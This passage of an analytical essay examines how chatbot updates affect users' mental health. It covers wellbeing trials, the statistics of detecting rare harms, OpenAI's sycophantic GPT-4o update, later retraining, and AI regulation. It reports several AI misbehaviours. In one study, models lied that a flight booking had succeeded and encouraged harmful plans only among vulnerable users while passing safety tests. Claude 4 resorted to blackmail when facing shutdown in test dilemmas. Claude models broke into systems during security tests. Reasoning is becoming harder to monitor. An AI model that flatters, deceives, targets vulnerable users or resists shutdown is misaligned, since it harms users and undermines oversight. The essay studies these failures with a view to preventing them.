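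If a family wins, a court will have found that ChatGPT probably contributed to one person's death. That finding would be important, but it would give little indication of how often such deaths occur. The suits may still improve the evidence, because the families' lawyers expect to examine terabytes of data, some of which may show what OpenAI measured and when. The suits will not give a balanced picture of the chatbot's effects, since people it helped have no reason to sue.

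### Why distress is common among heavy users

Chat logs and surveys cover far more people than lawsuits do, but they make it hard to tell whether a chatbot caused a user's distress. OpenAI estimates that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of suicidal planning. This figure includes people who came to ChatGPT because they were already desperate and because a chatbot is free, always available and easier to tell certain things than a friend is.

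This alone can make a harmless chatbot look dangerous. Imagine 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 are in distress, and a chatbot that has no effect on anyone's mood. If 30 percent of the distressed people use it heavily, and 10 percent of everyone else do, it has 10,200 heavy users. The share in distress is then:

- heavy users: 300 / 10,200 ≈ 2.9%
- everyone else: 700 / 89,800 ≈ 0.8%

Distress is nearly four times as common among the heavy users, although the chatbot caused none of it. The same pattern could hide a benefit. If the chatbot cheered up 100 of the 300 distressed heavy users, distress would still be more common among heavy users than among everyone else.

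Some recent surveys have linked frequent personal conversations with AI to anxiety and depression, but *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) points out that it is unclear which leads to which. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and others, 2026) reports that sustained companionship with an AI predicts lower well-being, and connects this with less human contact. Following the same people over time can help show which change came first, but something else may have caused both. A divorce, for example, might lead someone to see fewer friends and talk more to a chatbot.

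*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 981 people were asked to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who used it longest ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less, even after the researchers adjusted for how each person had started. Although the trial was randomised, participants chose how long to chat, so this finding is a correlation like those in the surveys.

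A companion study that surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users also found that very heavy use was associated with signs of dependence, but it has the same limitation. Hardly anyone in the trial was a heavy user by everyday standards. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged less than 28. The trial therefore provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours every night.

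### What randomised trials have found

Fang and colleagues randomly assigned participants to a chatbot that used text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to talk about personal subjects, impersonal subjects or whatever they liked. After four weeks, participants were on average slightly less lonely, but they also socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so the researchers could not rule out that holidays or the season explained both changes.

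The comparisons between groups are more informative, though less clear-cut than they seem. Once the researchers adjusted for time spent chatting, people with either voice ended up less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. But the voices also made people chat for longer, about six minutes a day compared with four. Adjusting for something the treatment changed can introduce differences between the groups that randomisation was meant to prevent. Participants assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose freely, but also less dependent. These results would have been hard to predict, which is an argument for testing such features before releasing them to everyone. The comparisons do not show whether using ChatGPT is better or worse than not using it.

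Experiments on sycophancy come closer to showing what an update might do, because they change a model's manner and little else. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) first compared 11 models with people. On general requests for advice, the models endorsed what users had done about 47 percent more often than human advisers did. The paper also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel, all by users the forum had judged to be in the wrong. In 51 percent of cases, the models told these users that they were not at fault.

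Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot, assigned at random. After eight rounds, those with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than the others did. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The experiment shows that sycophancy caused these differences, but it measured what people said just after the chat, not what they went on to do. The researchers had asked for fairly ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have been right to feel vindicated.

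In a longer study, Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Some had twelve conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of the same OpenAI model, and the rest had none. People with the sycophantic version became less satisfied with their real social lives than people with the neutral one, averaging 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. They spent as much time with others and their mood was no different, but by the end they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family.

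The effect is small, and the design probably made it larger than it would be in ordinary use. The researchers chose topics in which the participant was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship, because flattery matters most there. On the other hand, the chatbot had no memory of earlier conversations, as ChatGPT can, which may have made the effect smaller. The effects were no stronger among people with few social ties, so a company could not avoid them just by protecting those users.

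People tend to like sycophantic chatbots. When Ibrahim and colleagues let another 500 people try all three styles without labels, 54.6 percent wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because it seemed to understand them best. Participants in experiments by Cheng and colleagues also rated sycophantic answers as better and trusted the sycophantic model more. A company that chooses between two versions by asking which one users prefer may therefore pick the more harmful one, as OpenAI did in April 2025.

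These experiments compare one kind of chatbot with another. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, tested what happens when people stop using AI. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks, and randomly assigned them to have a browser extension block 36 AI services for either two weeks or one day.

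The two-week group became less lonely relative to the other group by a tenth of a standard deviation, enough to move a person from the middle of the range to about the 46th percentile for loneliness. They also met more people face to face, and some described asking relatives or colleagues things they would otherwise have asked the chatbot. They were still less lonely two weeks after the block ended. But the researchers found no effect on mood or broader well-being, and when asked how their social lives had changed, about as many people in the two-week group described little or no change as described an improvement.

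This trial's results call for caution because participants knew whether they had given up AI, and only people willing to do so for $40 a week could join. Also, 26 percent of the one-day group left before the final survey, compared with 14 percent of the two-week group. If contented people in the one-day group were more likely to leave, that group would look lonelier than it was. Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they gave more weight to participants who resembled the dropouts, which helps as long as those who stayed differed from those who left only in ways the researchers had measured.

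In the trial, people who had spent more time on ChatGPT each day did not gain more from stopping, but those who had held an account for longer did, perhaps because the chatbot had become part of their routines. A company that watches only for very long sessions could miss that change.

Other research finds either no harm or a benefit. In a 21-day trial with 183 people, chatting daily with an AI companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships compared with playing word games. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion (*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026)). Fang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which chatbots seemed to reduce loneliness in the short term and to help prevent suicides. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by De Freitas and others titled *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*.

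These results can all be true, because an AI companion may comfort someone who would otherwise spend the evening alone, while a work assistant may replace a chat with a colleague. The average effects in these trials look small enough to count as everyday risks for most people, and an ethics board would probably let a company test changes of this size. But averages don't show whether a few users come to serious harm.

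### Too few people to detect rare harm

The four main trials above had about 3,800 participants in total (of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, this counts only the live-chat one). If a chatbot seriously harms one user in 10,000, the expected number of cases across all four trials is 0.4. The trials were too small to detect a harm that rare, so its absence from their results is not reassuring.

A company has many more users, but even a fairly large test can be too small. Suppose that a serious harm strikes one user in 10,000 on the old version during a test, and that an update doubles the rate. If 50,000 people use each version, the company can expect 5 cases on the old version and 10 on the new. The difference between the two counts then has a standard deviation of about

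√(5 + 10) ≈ 3.9

The expected difference of 5 is only about 1.3 times as large, so the company could easily see 7 cases on each version, or more on the old one. The picture changes as the groups grow:

| People on each version | Expected cases, old version | Expected cases, new version | Difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 5 | 10 | 1.3 |
| 235,000 | 23.5 | 47 | 2.8 |
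| 5 million | 500 | 1,000 | 12.9 |

If one version of a chatbot doubled the rate of a harm, a company that gave each version to 235,000 people would have roughly an 80 percent chance of seeing a difference of at least two standard deviations. With 5 million people on each version, it would almost certainly detect the doubling. To have the same 80 percent chance of detecting an increase of one fifth, it would need about 4.3 million people on each version. No university could supply that many, but less than 1 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users would be enough.

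All this assumes that the company can recognise every case. An automated detector that catches 90 percent of real cases and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else would undo most of the advantage of a large sample. With 5 million people on each version and twice as much serious harm on the new one, it would flag about 50,400 people on the old version and 50,900 on the new. The standard deviation of that difference would be about 320, so the doubling would again produce a difference of only about 1.4 standard deviations. The detector might also make more errors with one version than the other, for instance by flagging a warmer tone as a sign of dependence. The company would need clinicians to check many of the flagged conversations without knowing which version each came from.

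On the public evidence, the severe cases in the lawsuits could be coincidences, or an update could have caused thousands of such cases. The lack of proof is only weak evidence in the company's favour, because only the company could have looked for it.

### Keeping some users on the old version

A company that gives everyone an update at once loses its comparison group. It can keep one by leaving a random group of users, often called a holdback, on the old version for several months. Both groups then live through the same holidays, exams and bad news, so any lasting difference between them that is too large for chance must come from the update. The company can also detect slow effects that a two-week test before the release would miss, such as people gradually seeing less of their friends.

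The comparison works only if the company keeps counting everyone it assigned to each version. Suppose the new version upsets vulnerable people and many of them quit. If the company then counted only those who remained, the new version might seem to have made its users healthier. The company would also have to stop changing the two versions, or accept that it was measuring the combined effect of several updates. It would probably have to ask people about their lives too, because its logs contain little of that information.

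Making some users wait for a new version raises an ethical problem because the delay could harm them. If one percent of ChatGPT's users had to wait, about 18,000 of them would show signs of suicidal planning in any given week, at the rate OpenAI has estimated. If the new version handles such conversations better, the company would be withholding that improvement from people who urgently need it, to gain knowledge that mostly benefits others.

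Medical researchers face the same conflict and try to resolve it with a principle called equipoise, which allows them to assign patients to treatments at random as long as experts are genuinely uncertain which treatment is better. A company will usually say that its new model is better, but it may have good evidence that the model writes better code and none about whether it makes people lonelier. There is often real uncertainty about whether a change in warmth or memory is an improvement. When a company has strong evidence that an update fixes a dangerous fault, that uncertainty is gone and everyone should get the fix.

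Many updates contain both a safety fix and an untested change to the chatbot's manner. If engineers can separate the two, the company could give everyone the fix and hold back only the change in manner. Otherwise, it could give everyone the whole update on randomly assigned dates over, say, eight weeks. Nobody would wait longer than that for the fix, and each week the company could compare users who already had the update with those who did not. This comparison would miss any harm that takes longer than eight weeks to develop.

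A holdback without consent also raises the objections that apply to any hidden test. Recruiting volunteers would avoid these, and Zhao and colleagues show that people will agree to considerable changes in their use of AI when researchers explain the study and pay them. Recruiting 470,000 volunteers, enough to detect the doubling in the example, would cost about $10.5 million at the $22.25 that each participant in their trial could earn for completing the surveys. Dropout would be a bigger obstacle than money. A fifth of the participants in that trial did not complete the final survey. With 235,000 people on each version, the same rate would mean 47,000 dropouts in each group, while the versions would differ by about 24 cases. If people in crisis were the ones who stopped answering, the trial could miss the harm completely.

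## How incidents change the next model

When a company finds that its chatbot is harming people, users benefit only if the company changes the next version for their sake. Defenders of iterative deployment assume it will, but the company can also use the same data to learn what keeps people coming back. In 2025, OpenAI learned from GPT-4o both how the model harmed users and what kept them coming back.

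### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In March 2025, Sam Altman and other leaders at OpenAI began getting emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They found that OpenAI was then searching conversations for problems such as fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation, but not for signs of psychological distress.

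OpenAI was also preparing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Engineers made many candidate versions, and the company picked a handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety to A/B test with some users. Users preferred the answers of one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, return rates had become an important measure at OpenAI. In early 2023, the company had hired an audience measurement firm to track usage, which was controversial among staff who cared more about impressive research.

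According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better use of memory, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. In an early explanation, OpenAI said that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It had also seen memory make flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it generally does.

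The two accounts differ on how clearly testers warned the company. OpenAI wrote that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, although some expert testers worried about the model's tone and some thought it "felt" slightly off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and praise users, and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts can be true if these worries never reached the formal review.

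OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, whereas Anthropic had developed one in 2022. HH was nevertheless misaligned by OpenAI's own written standard. As Fortune pointed out, the company's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, states that the assistant exists to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time".

OpenAI launched HH because the users who had tried it liked it, and later described this decision as "the wrong call". Willison thought its biggest mistake was to give automated tests and A/B results more weight than the judgment of people who had talked to the model. Delaying the launch for a week or two to find out what the testers had noticed would have done the company little harm. Shelving every update that felt slightly off would go too far, because a tester's vague unease is weak evidence and some of those updates would be good.

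The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT's praise was absurd. One asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. It edited the system prompt late that night to reduce the flattery and began the rollback on Monday. On Tuesday afternoon Altman said that all free users had the old version back.

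The version OpenAI restored had a milder form of the same fault. OpenAI told users that this version, a late-March update called GG, was more balanced, but Altman had just written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic and annoying, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI chose GG because going back further would have meant losing improvements in maths, science and coding. GG again became the default for hundreds of millions of people. A rollback works best when a single update introduces the fault, but this fault had built up over more than one.

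In its two statements about the episode, OpenAI promised several reforms:

- It would test for sycophancy before launches, and let behaviour problems block a launch even if A/B tests looked good.
- It would give more weight to staff who had talked to the model.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a version before its release.
- It would change how it used feedback, so that users' long-term satisfaction counted heavily.
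- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI kept at least some of these promises. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophancy in early A/B tests was less common than with the latest GPT-4o, by 69 percent among free users and 75 percent among paying users. In 2026 it also refused to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model behaved badly. The volunteer phase comes closest to what an ethics board would ask for, but OpenAI promised it only "in some cases".

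### How ratings can reward flattery

Several changes to the weighting of reward signals can also combine to favour flattery, even if each looks harmless. Suppose the main reward signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings score them 0.4 and 0.9. The main signal starts with a weight of 0.9 and the ratings with 0.1. Two teams then each move 0.15 of the weight from the main signal to the ratings. After either change alone, the honest answer still scores higher, by 0.70 to 0.675, but after both, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.64.

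| | Weight of main signal | Weight of ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the changes | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Either change alone | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.675 |
| Both changes | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.72 |

Each team would find that the honest answer still scores highest, and the fault would appear only in the combined model. The honest answer loses its lead once the ratings' weight passes 2/7, or about 0.29. Each team would therefore have to report how much its change had shrunk that lead, because a pass alone would not show this.

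The example is invented, but when OpenAI's staff examined HH, they similarly concluded that they had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked. Removing ratings altogether would discard useful information, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. A company could investigate what people disliked without rewarding everything they liked.

User preferences had shaped GPT-4o well before the April update. The Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* reports that ChatGPT showed users two answers to choose between millions of times a day, and that OpenAI trained the model on their choices. Staff called the method "local user preference optimization". Early versions trained heavily this way did not score much better on OpenAI's own science and reasoning tests, and the main benefit was apparently that people liked the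 model more.

### Choosing versions by return rate

A company can also end up with a flattering chatbot without training on ratings. This can happen if it makes several versions that happen to differ in how much they flatter, then releases the one people return to most. If flattery makes people slightly more likely to return, the released version will tend to flatter more than the average version.

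The size of this effect depends on the number of candidates and on how closely flattery and return rates go together. Among five candidates whose return rates vary at random in the usual bell-shaped way, the best will on average be 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. If the correlation between flattery and return rate is 0.5, the winner's expected flattery is

0.5 × 1.16 ≈ 0.58

standard deviations above the mean. One such step may be hard to notice. But if each winner is the starting point for the next set of candidates, and they vary as much as before, five rounds add up to about 2.9 standard deviations. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year.

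Selecting among versions of a model is still a much weaker influence than training. Picking one of five versions conveys at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits about what users want, while training can draw on millions of their choices. A developer can also test the winning version for flattery and reject it if it flatters users. But without such a test, selection can favour traits that nobody intended or thought to measure, such as ending every answer with a question that invites another message.

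In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had changed how it used feedback and was working on better measures of long-term usefulness. It still tracked return rates, although HH had done well on them. GPT-5 came with a router, software that decides which of several models answers a question. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company continuously trains the router on signals from use, including which answers people prefer and whether answers are correct. User preferences therefore still affected which answers people got.

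### A warning from simulated users

Several months before HH, researchers had warned about training on user feedback. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with a small open model from Meta that already had safety training. The model talked to simulated users, and another language model gave each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down as the user might have. The team trained the model to give more answers like those that earned a thumbs-up, then repeated the cycle with the updated model.

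In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a flight with a tool that failed, and the user could not see the error. Users tended to react badly when the chatbot admitted the failure. After training, it often claimed the booking had succeeded, or tried to discourage the user from travelling, for example by mentioning the weather in New York. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage violence, theft or drug use when the user wanted encouragement.

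The most worrying result came from a version of the therapy setting in which only 2 percent of users rewarded harmful answers. The descriptions of these users hinted that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Averaging over all users would also hide most of the harm, and a company's expert testers are unlikely to write like the people at risk.

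Williams and colleagues tried two main fixes. Mixing in ordinary safety training had little effect on the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests, so the model looked safer than it was. The second fix used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting it replaced lies about bookings with subtler attempts to talk users out of booking.

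The models were small by today's standards, and the researchers chose settings where they expected trouble. They acknowledged that some of their simulated users were unrealistic, and they included no real ones. The GPT-4o incident later confirmed that ratings can push a widely used chatbot towards flattery, but HH flattered people in general, and there is no public evidence that it had learned to single out vulnerable users. Anthropic's later study of disempowerment is somewhat reassuring because the preference model it tested did not strongly favour disempowering answers. The 2024 experiment is still a good reason to test models separately on conversations with vulnerable people, because a fault that affects 2 percent of users barely changes the average.

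### The retraining of October 2025

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. It was less inclined to validate whatever users believed and pushed back more against delusions. OpenAI then retrained it for conversations with people in distress, and launched the new version on 3 October, according to OpenAI. The company followed a five-step process:

1. **Define the problem.** Staff described the possible harms in detailed guides, along with good and bad ways for the model to respond.
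2. **Measure it.** They used tests, real conversations and research with users to see where the model failed.
3. **Check the definitions.** Outside experts in mental health and safety reviewed the guides.
4. **Reduce the risk.** Engineers retrained the model and changed the product.
5. **Measure again.** They checked whether the changes had worked and revised them where necessary.

More than 170 clinicians helped, for example by writing ideal answers or rating the model's. OpenAI published three kinds of result.

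| Subject | Fall in failing answers in real use (OpenAI's estimate) | Fall in undesired answers (clinicians' ratings) | Answers that met the standard in OpenAI's automated test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 65% | 39% | 27% before, 92% after |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% before, 91% after |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | About 80% | 42% | 50% before, 97% after |

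The clinicians compared the October model with GPT-4o, while OpenAI's other two measures compared it with the August version of GPT-5. If GPT-5 was already safer than GPT-4o in August, the clinicians should have seen the larger improvement, but they saw a smaller one. OpenAI's other measures may have overstated the improvement, because they checked whether answers followed the same guides the company had used to teach the model. The conversations the clinicians rated were also especially difficult, and the model may have improved less on these than in ordinary use.

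Disagreement among the clinicians could also account for the gap. When several of them judged the same answer, they agreed only 71 to 77 percent of the time. Suppose that the true share of bad answers fell from 30 to 10 percent, a drop of two-thirds, and that each clinician misjudged 15 percent of answers at random. Two clinicians would then agree about 74.5 percent of the time, and they would call this many answers bad:

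- old model: 0.30 × 0.85 + 0.70 × 0.15 = 36%
- new model: 0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90 × 0.15 = 22%

The measured fall would be only 39 percent, because random mistakes make a good model and a bad one look more alike. So the clinicians' lower figures do not show that OpenAI exaggerated. But if the clinicians disagreed because they had different ideas of a good answer, there is no single true rate.

Outside researchers also found improvement. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and Common Sense Media found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems and gave more specific advice, but still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that GPT-5 handled simulated crises much better than before, but did less well when people said they felt addicted to chatbots.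 OpenAI reported more than 95 percent reliability in its own tests of long conversations.

These results are good evidence that the model's answers improved, though OpenAI did not report whether the people who received them were better off.

### When users miss the old model

Some users disliked GPT-5, the safer model. They found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI had planned to remove GPT-4o when it released GPT-5, but after protests it restored GPT-4o for paying users within days. Altman wrote to users on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o", according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

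In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". He told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the new, safer version was not connecting with users, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. A memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. In the same month, Altman said that OpenAI had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", so ChatGPT could be friendlier again. Users could now choose its personality, such as "candid" or "friendly".

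In December, Altman declared a "code red" and delayed other projects so that staff could work on ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). The Mainstream reported that he also wanted teams to rely more on one-click feedback from users and less on professional reviewers. OpenAI now had tests for sycophancy and may have learned to use such feedback more safely, but only seven months earlier it had named this kind of feedback as a likely cause of HH's flattery.

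OpenAI had faced a similar choice before ChatGPT existed. In 2020 the companion app Replika was using OpenAI's technology, and some users became so attached to their chatbots that they were distraught when Replika began charging for erotic messages. Gretchen Krueger, who then worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the company's model answered questions about suicide and eating disorders, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. After an internal debate, OpenAI and Replika stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its models for adult content. Krueger later said that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it would allow erotic conversations for adults, and said it would ask a new council of experts how these conversations might affect users' wellbeing.

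A warmer chatbot is not necessarily bad for its users. Many adults prefer a friendly tone, and OpenAI (2026) explained that some users had also relied on GPT-4o for creative work. A chatbot can be warm and still tell someone that their plan is bad. But a company can't tell from a thumbs-up or a return visit whether the user liked the warmth or the flattery, so if it wants only the warmth, it has to test for flattery separately.

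OpenAI used feedback from GPT-4o's admirers to shape GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had more personality and let users adjust the models' warmth and enthusiasm. It then retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. The share was low partly because OpenAI did not let free users choose the model. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimated that 0.1 percent was about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The true number was probably larger, because the New York Times had put daily users in the hundreds of millions.

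Some of these people were deeply upset. A clinical psychologist told Quiroz-Gutierrez that losing the chatbot could feel like losing a friend, and that some were losing a support system they relied on. A few tried to build their own versions using GPT-4o, which OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms was still available to software developers. Their distress was a reason to retire the model gradually and help those who depended on it, but a poor reason to keep it indefinitely, since the attachment was part of what had worried OpenAI. The company gave about two weeks' notice. A month later it also retired GPT-5.1, one of the models it had made warmer in response to their complaints.

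The later models may have lost some of the October improvement. In OpenAI's study of replayed conversations, replies that encourage unhealthy emotional reliance became more common between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The increase shows that a company has to keep measuring a fault after repairing it, though it does not prove that the pursuit of warmth was responsible.

### Grok and the limits of a quick fix

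Some failures come mostly from a chatbot's instructions, which makes the first repair much easier. For a short time in July 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic comments, as Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) recounts. xAI apologised and blamed an update to code separate from the language model. The company said that for 16 hours, old instructions had made Grok prone to echo posts by users of the social network X, including extremist ones. xAI removed the instructions, which had told Grok, among other things, to match the tone of a post and keep its reply engaging.

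Like HH, Grok failed partly because its makers had pushed it to please the people it answered. But Grok's replies were public, so anyone could see what had gone wrong, whereas most of GPT-4o's flattery was in private conversations. xAI could also fix the problem by deleting a few lines of text, while OpenAI had to restore an older model and then train a better one.

Deleting the instructions left the model itself unchanged. Another model might have followed the same instructions without becoming antisemitic, so Grok's training probably contributed to the failure. Anthropic argues that such sudden changes of character happen because nobody has a good understanding of where a model's character traits come from. If that is right, a different instruction could trigger the same failure even after the original one is removed.

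### Whether repairs carry over to new situations

After an incident, a company has a set of bad conversations, and the obvious fix is to train the model to respond better to similar ones. Anthropic tested how well this works after finding that its Claude 4 models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair, which it can use for blackmail.

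Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the model behaved well. To their surprise, this had little effect. They then tried training it on answers that explained why a choice was right, and finally on conversations in which a user, rather than the model, faced a dilemma and asked for advice.

| Training material | Misbehaviour in the test dilemmas |
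|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with ethical reasons (about 30 million tokens) | About 3% |
| More of the same (85 million tokens) | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas (3 million tokens) | About 1% |

The advice was the better repair, although the last two rows look equally good. It needed about one twenty-eighth as much text and improved the model's behaviour most in a separate, broader set of automated audits. Training on dilemmas close to the test improved the test score without reducing misbehaviour in those audits. Kutasov and colleagues regard such training as risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

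This happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic trained it on invented dilemmas like the test, and it almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the newer methods. These included training on stories about AI systems that behave well and on documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic explains how the model should behave and why. In one experiment, training on such stories and documents reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although they were not about blackmail. In a related experiment, the benefit of training on the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning.

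Kutasov and colleagues also looked for the cause and concluded that Claude 4's safety training had left a gap. Nearly all of that training had consisted of ordinary chats, while the test gave the model tools and let it act. They concluded that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned from text about AI, including science fiction. A company that releases an agent after years of experience with a chatbot could have the same gap in its safety training.

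None of these experiments was about flattery, and most used small or medium-sized models, but they suggest how to check a fix after an incident like HH. If users complained about false praise for business plans, the company should also test how the retrained model responds to someone who has quarrelled with a sister or wants to stop taking medicine. It should keep some of the original complaints out of the training data so that it can use them to test the model fairly.

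A company also cannot assume that a repair that worked on one model will work on its successor. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how they should behave, then gave them further alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could adopt different values if the earlier documents differed.

Finding fixes has become easier. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes how Claude, working on its own, searched for ways to reduce 10 kinds of failure, including privacy violations. Claude found training methods that improved the target benchmarks for all 10 without making the models less capable. This could greatly shorten the time between an incident and a fix. But improvement on the benchmark a fix targets is weaker evidence than good behaviour in situations the training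 did not cover, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed.

Later events made Anthropic more cautious about its own success. After Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests in 2026, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to poor security and to two alignment problems. The models reasoned their way to conclusions that suited them and were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both problems in reports on earlier models, but its training had not removed them.

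Lindsey (2026) wrote *Interpretability team priorities update* in December for the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models. Lindsey judged that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the experiments in *Teaching Claude Why*, which showed that some methods carry over much better than others, but it suggests that even a company that knows about those methods cannot yet rely on them.

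Lindsey also warns that repairs may become harder to check. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. If a retrained model gives better answers, developers who read only what it writes may not be able to tell whether it has stopped trying to please people or has become subtler about it. Lindsey's team therefore wants to monitor the model's internal activity.

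## Who can oversee or stop a release

OpenAI did not need anyone's permission to release the version of GPT-4o that flattered users to hundreds of millions of people in April 2025. None of the main American laws on AI requires a company to get approval before releasing a new version, and neither does the European Union's AI Act for general chatbots. Outsiders mostly learn about a release when the public does, and step in later if something goes wrong. Several laws set conditions, but most of them concern specialised uses, such as hiring, or catastrophes.

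| Rule | Whom it covers | What triggers a duty | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 60 and 61 | Companies that test high-risk systems on people before sale | The test | General chatbots, and systems already on sale |
| EU AI Act, Articles 72 and 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Sale of the system, or a serious incident | Most general chatbots |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general models | Release of the model, or a serious incident | Users' consent and prior approval |
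| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | A new or substantially changed model, or a critical safety incident | Harm to users one at a time |
| California's SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Offering the chatbot | Tests of updates, and what later happens to users |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of the largest models | A safety incident | Much the same as SB 53 |

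### Consent for a small test but not for a mass release

The AI Act classes software that ranks job applicants as high-risk, along with systems that mark exams or assess credit. Under Article 60, a company that wants to test such software on real applicants must send a testing plan to a national authority and get its approval, which in many countries is automatic if the authority doesn't reply within 30 days. The company must also register the test in an EU database, make sure that people can reverse the software's decisions, and finish within six months, or a year if it explains why it needs longer. Under Article 61, it must tell applicants the test's purpose, length and possible inconvenience before getting their informed consent. Applicants may leave at any time and have their data deleted.

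Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is a marked-up copy of the Act that shows these articles alongside the changes the EU made in July 2026. One change in the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lets companies run such tests on AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as toys.

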